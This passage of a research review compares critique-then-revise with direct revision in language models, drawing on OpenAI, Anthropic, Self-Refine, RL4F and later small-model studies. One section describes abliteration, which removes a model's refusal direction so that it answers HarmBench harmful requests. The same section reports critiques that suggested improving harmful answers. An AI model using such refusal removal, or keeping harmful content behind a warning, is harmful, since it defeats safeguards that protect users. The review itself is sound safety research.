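### OpenAI's test on summaries

The closest comparison to Anthropic's came out six months earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained five models to write short summaries that each answered a question about a passage, to critique those summaries, and to revise them with and without a critique. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game setting, and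 the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft.

The researchers compared each revision with the same model's original summary. Critique-based and direct revisions both clearly beat the original for large models, but neither made much difference for small ones. Critique-based revisions beat direct ones only when the model wrote several critiques and the researchers used the one it rated most helpful.

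That comparison gives critiques an advantage, because writing several of them and then a revision takes more computation than writing one direct revision. When the model also made eight attempts at direct revision and picked the one it judged least likely to be flawed, direct revision improved and possibly outperformed critiques. The results are noisy, but Saunders and colleagues conclude that critiques may not be competitive at equal computation.

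The two papers' results roughly agree for large models, where a single unselected critique added little or nothing, but they differ for small ones. Anthropic's small models gained the most from critiques. OpenAI's small models gained almost nothing from revising at all, even though labelers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries. These models did especially badly when they had to revise every summary from a critique.

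The task probably explains much of this. Repairing a summary or a story is harder than replacing a harmful answer, because the model has to find the right detail in the passage and leave the rest intact.

Training may matter too. OpenAI trained every model on human-written critiques and on both kinds of revision, while Anthropic's models had only five worked examples in their prompt. If critiques helped Anthropic's small models mainly by keeping them on task, OpenAI's training may have removed that benefit by teaching the task directly.

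In OpenAI's main comparison, the model could keep its original summary if it scored the revision lower. This option hides bad revisions, so revising seemed neither to help nor to hurt small models that had it, but they did badly without it. Anthropic's loop always used the revision, but its initial responses were often so harmful that almost any rewrite was safer.

The paper ranks OpenAI's models by their prediction error on the training tasks instead of by parameter count, because the models had different pretraining data. This makes it hard to say at what size revision begins to work.

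Another of OpenAI's results may explain why direct revision works so well. The models were better at telling good summaries from bad ones than their critiques implied, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues infer that even large models leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques. A model revising directly may be able to use some of that knowledge.

The critiques still helped people find flaws. Labelers who saw them found a planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. A critique that adds nothing to a revision may therefore still be useful if a person will check the answer. This partly supports Anthropic's hope for transparency, though it doesn't show that critiques explain revisions.

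### Generic and mistaken feedback

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model criticise and revise its own work for up to four rounds, with no extra training. On three tasks, they also replaced the model's specific feedback with generic feedback or none.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
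| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which were strong models for their time, did better with critiques than with no feedback on every task, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's result for its largest model. Generic feedback, such as an instruction to improve the efficiency of the code, is a closer match for Anthropic's direct revision than no feedback is, because Anthropic's revision request usually repeated the standard that the answer had to meet. Compared with generic feedback, specific critiques added only 1.5 points for code and 2.4 for acronyms, but 12 for sentiment reversal. Each task used a single model, so the table can't show whether critiques matter less as models grow.

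Critiques added little in mathematics, where the critic often couldn't find the fault. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, and its score rose only from 74.8% to 75.0%. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than 5% when an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong.

A critic that reports nonexistent faults can do more damage. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) kept one large model, GPT-3, as the reviser and varied the source of the critiques. For direct revision, GPT-3 was given only the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." The other conditions used critiques from a much smaller model trained on example critiques, from the same small model after reinforcement learning that rewarded it when GPT-3's revisions improved, or from a reference set of correct critiques. The table shows the percentage of word lists that GPT-3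 put in exact alphabetical order and, for everyday plans and summaries, the ROUGE-L score out of 100, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Source of critique | Sorted lists | Plans | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 65.9% | 15.5 | 50.9 |
| Critic trained on examples | 38.9% | 18.5 | 50.7 |
| Critic with reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 21.3 | 52.6 |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% | 39.1 | 55.8 |

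GPT-3 had sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly before any revision, so the critic trained only on examples made its results much worse. Reinforcement learning fixed this problem, but the resulting critic beat direct revision by only 0.2 points, about two lists in a test set of 1,000. Critiques helped more with plans. On the summaries, which came from OpenAI's dataset, the ordinary trained critic roughly tied with direct revision, much as unselected critiques had in OpenAI's own test.

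The researchers also tested self-critique on the lists, with GPT-3 writing both the critiques and the revisions, and accuracy fell to 21.6%. A newer version of GPT-3 reached 58.6%, still below the accuracy of the original answers. These figures come from one prompt, and one of its three worked examples is slightly wrong because the feedback puts "whimsical" at the end of a list that also contains "zestful".

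Bad critiques did much less damage in Constitutional AI, where revisions generally improved answers even though the critiques were often inaccurate. A list has only one correct order, so acting on a false complaint about a correct list makes it wrong, whereas a false complaint that an answer encourages crime will usually just make the next answer more cautious. The accuracy of critiques therefore matters less for harmlessness scores than for most other tasks, and Anthropic's result is a poor guide to how inaccurate critiques affect those tasks.

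In *RL4F*, Akyürek and colleagues also write that the largest models at both OpenAI and Anthropic did better with direct revision than with their own critiques. This contradicts Anthropic's chart caption, which puts critiqued revisions slightly ahead at every size. The claim fits OpenAI's paper better, but there it rests on the noisy comparison in which direct revision had eight attempts.

They also cite both papers for the idea that models below roughly 50 billion parameters can't understand a critique and act on it. But in Anthropic's experiment, critiques helped models of that size most. Their own tests are better evidence, since only the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 could use critiques to revise, though these tests also involved tasks other than harmlessness.

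### Harmful requests to small models

Two papers from 2025 return to harmlessness and run Anthropic's loop on small modern models. Neither includes direct revision.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They first suppressed the models' refusals by removing a single direction from their internal activity, a technique called abliteration. Each model then answered each request, criticised its answer and rewrote it.

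The two models built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, improved most. One of them, which had also learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, stopped producing harmful content in several categories. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved much less, mostly because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer better. Llama 3.1 often noticed the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

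Gemma and Qwen still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety, so they hadn't simply lost the concept of harm. But abliteration damaged them more than it damaged the Llama models. Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The gap between model families may therefore be partly a side effect of how the researchers prepared the models.

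Direct revision might have done just as well here, or better. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful, which is enough to produce a safe answer without a critique. When a critique missed the harm, it may have discouraged changes by suggesting that none were needed. Chacón Menke and Tan could have checked this by running the same prompt without the critique.

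Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, went further by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own revised answers to about 10,000 harmful prompts, then training it on preferences between pairs of responses. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Helpfulness, measured by a separate conversation test, fell by 9.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the preferences in the second stage, so the safety gain can't be attributed entirely to the model's own critiques.

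The trained model also ended some answers by repeating the same polite sign-off many times. Zhang traced this to strings of emojis in the revisions. A harmlessness score would probably miss a fault like that, yet it passed into the next model. It is unknown whether the critiques contributed to the emojis, because Zhang had no model trained on direct revisions for comparison.

Zhang suggests that the ability to self-improve may appear only in larger models, and that the 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem because of its greater capacity. Zhang's experiment used one model of one size, so it can't establish either point. A simpler first test would be to remove the emojis from the training data, which Zhang recommends but didn't try.

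### How large a model has to be

Research on moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid biased answers when instructed to, provides some separate evidence about size. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters and found that this ability emerged at 22 billion (*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, 2023).

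Part of that threshold comes from the test. On a set of questions about stereotypes, models below 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias even without the instruction, so they had little to correct. A second test, on pronouns and occupations, is better evidence for the threshold because models of every size followed occupational gender statistics to a similar degree without the instruction. The instruction reduced this only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

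Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, later put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters. Their model of that size, Microsoft's Phi-3, had undergone safety training and outperformed Llama-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters on the stereotype questions. The next smaller model they tested had only 1 billion parameters, so 3.8 billion is just the size of the smallest tested model that succeeded. How a model was trained evidently matters a great deal, and Anthropic's 2022 size pattern shouldn't be read as a fixed rule about parameter counts.

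Both papers compare a plain instruction with an instruction followed by written reasoning. This is similar to the choice between revising directly and writing a critique first, but neither paper tests critiques of an existing answer. In Ganguli and colleagues' stereotype test, the instruction alone cut the 175-billion-parameter model's bias score by about 43%, and the instruction with reasoning cut it by about 84%. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning beat the plain instruction on every task only at 70 billion parameters, and that it made their 13-billion-parameter model worse.

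On the stereotype questions, written text helped large models more than small ones, as it did when Anthropic's models judged pairs of responses. These questions also have a single correct answer, and the model has to notice that the question's text doesn't support the obvious guess.

### Critique and revision in one response

Recent work has moved the critique from the training data into the model's response. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to do three things in one response: draft an answer, judge it against a list of principles that can be new to the model, and then either keep it or critique and revise it.

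The method grew out of a prompting technique in *Reflect* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group. *Reflect* reports that Self-Refine's original prompts sometimes produced feedback about general helpfulness or harmlessness instead of the principles supplied, which hurt the results. The newer method addresses such weaknesses through training, first on example critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1 and then with reinforcement learning.

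Across five models, the trained models won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their prompt, and 66.8–86.9% of comparisons with models prompted to critique and revise. A judge model scored these comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Human annotators also preferred the trained model in 75% of 76 comparisons with prompted critique.

Some of that second advantage comes from revising more often. The trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo model revised 96.9% of its drafts, and the prompted version 46.5%. When both revised, the trained model's win rate dropped from 66.8% to 55.0%, within the margin of error of a tie. The trained 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's win rate dropped only from 86.9% to 82.9%, so its training seems to have improved the revisions themselves.

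Bell and colleagues also trained a version of the Olmo model with Constitutional AI. Their method beat it in about 77% of comparisons on general principles, whether or not the Constitutional AI model had the principles in its prompt. On financial questions, the win rate was 78.8% without the principles and 59.0% with them. The test suits their method, since Constitutional AI teaches a fixed set of principles and doesn't try to prepare a model for new ones. The two models also differ in much more than the critique, so we can't tell from this result how much the critique contributes.

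The paper's ablations don't isolate the critique's effect either. They remove the reinforcement learning or replace the judge that guides it with a weaker one, but keep the critique. None trains a model to go straight from draft to revision under the same rewards. That experiment would be especially informative because the rewards depend on the response's format and length and on the quality of the draft and final answer, but not on whether the critique is correct. A model could learn to write excellent revisions after poor critiques, and the researchers acknowledge that their results can't rule out final answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

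Another recent paper, *Statutory AI* (2026), compares four rounds of Anthropic's loop with a rival critique method based on legal norms. The share of vulnerable outputs fell by at least 42 percentage points with Anthropic's loop and at least 52 with the rival, which suggests that the way a critique is set up can matter. But both drops are measured from the initial output, so this paper also lacks a comparison with direct revision.

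No laboratory seems to have published a comparison of critiqued and direct revision on a frontier model in 2025 or 2026. Such a test would be harder to design now because many current models reason in writing before they answer. A model asked for a direct revision may well criticise the draft in its reasoning first. Researchers would have to turn that reasoning off, or check how much of it amounts to a critique, before they could call the revision direct.
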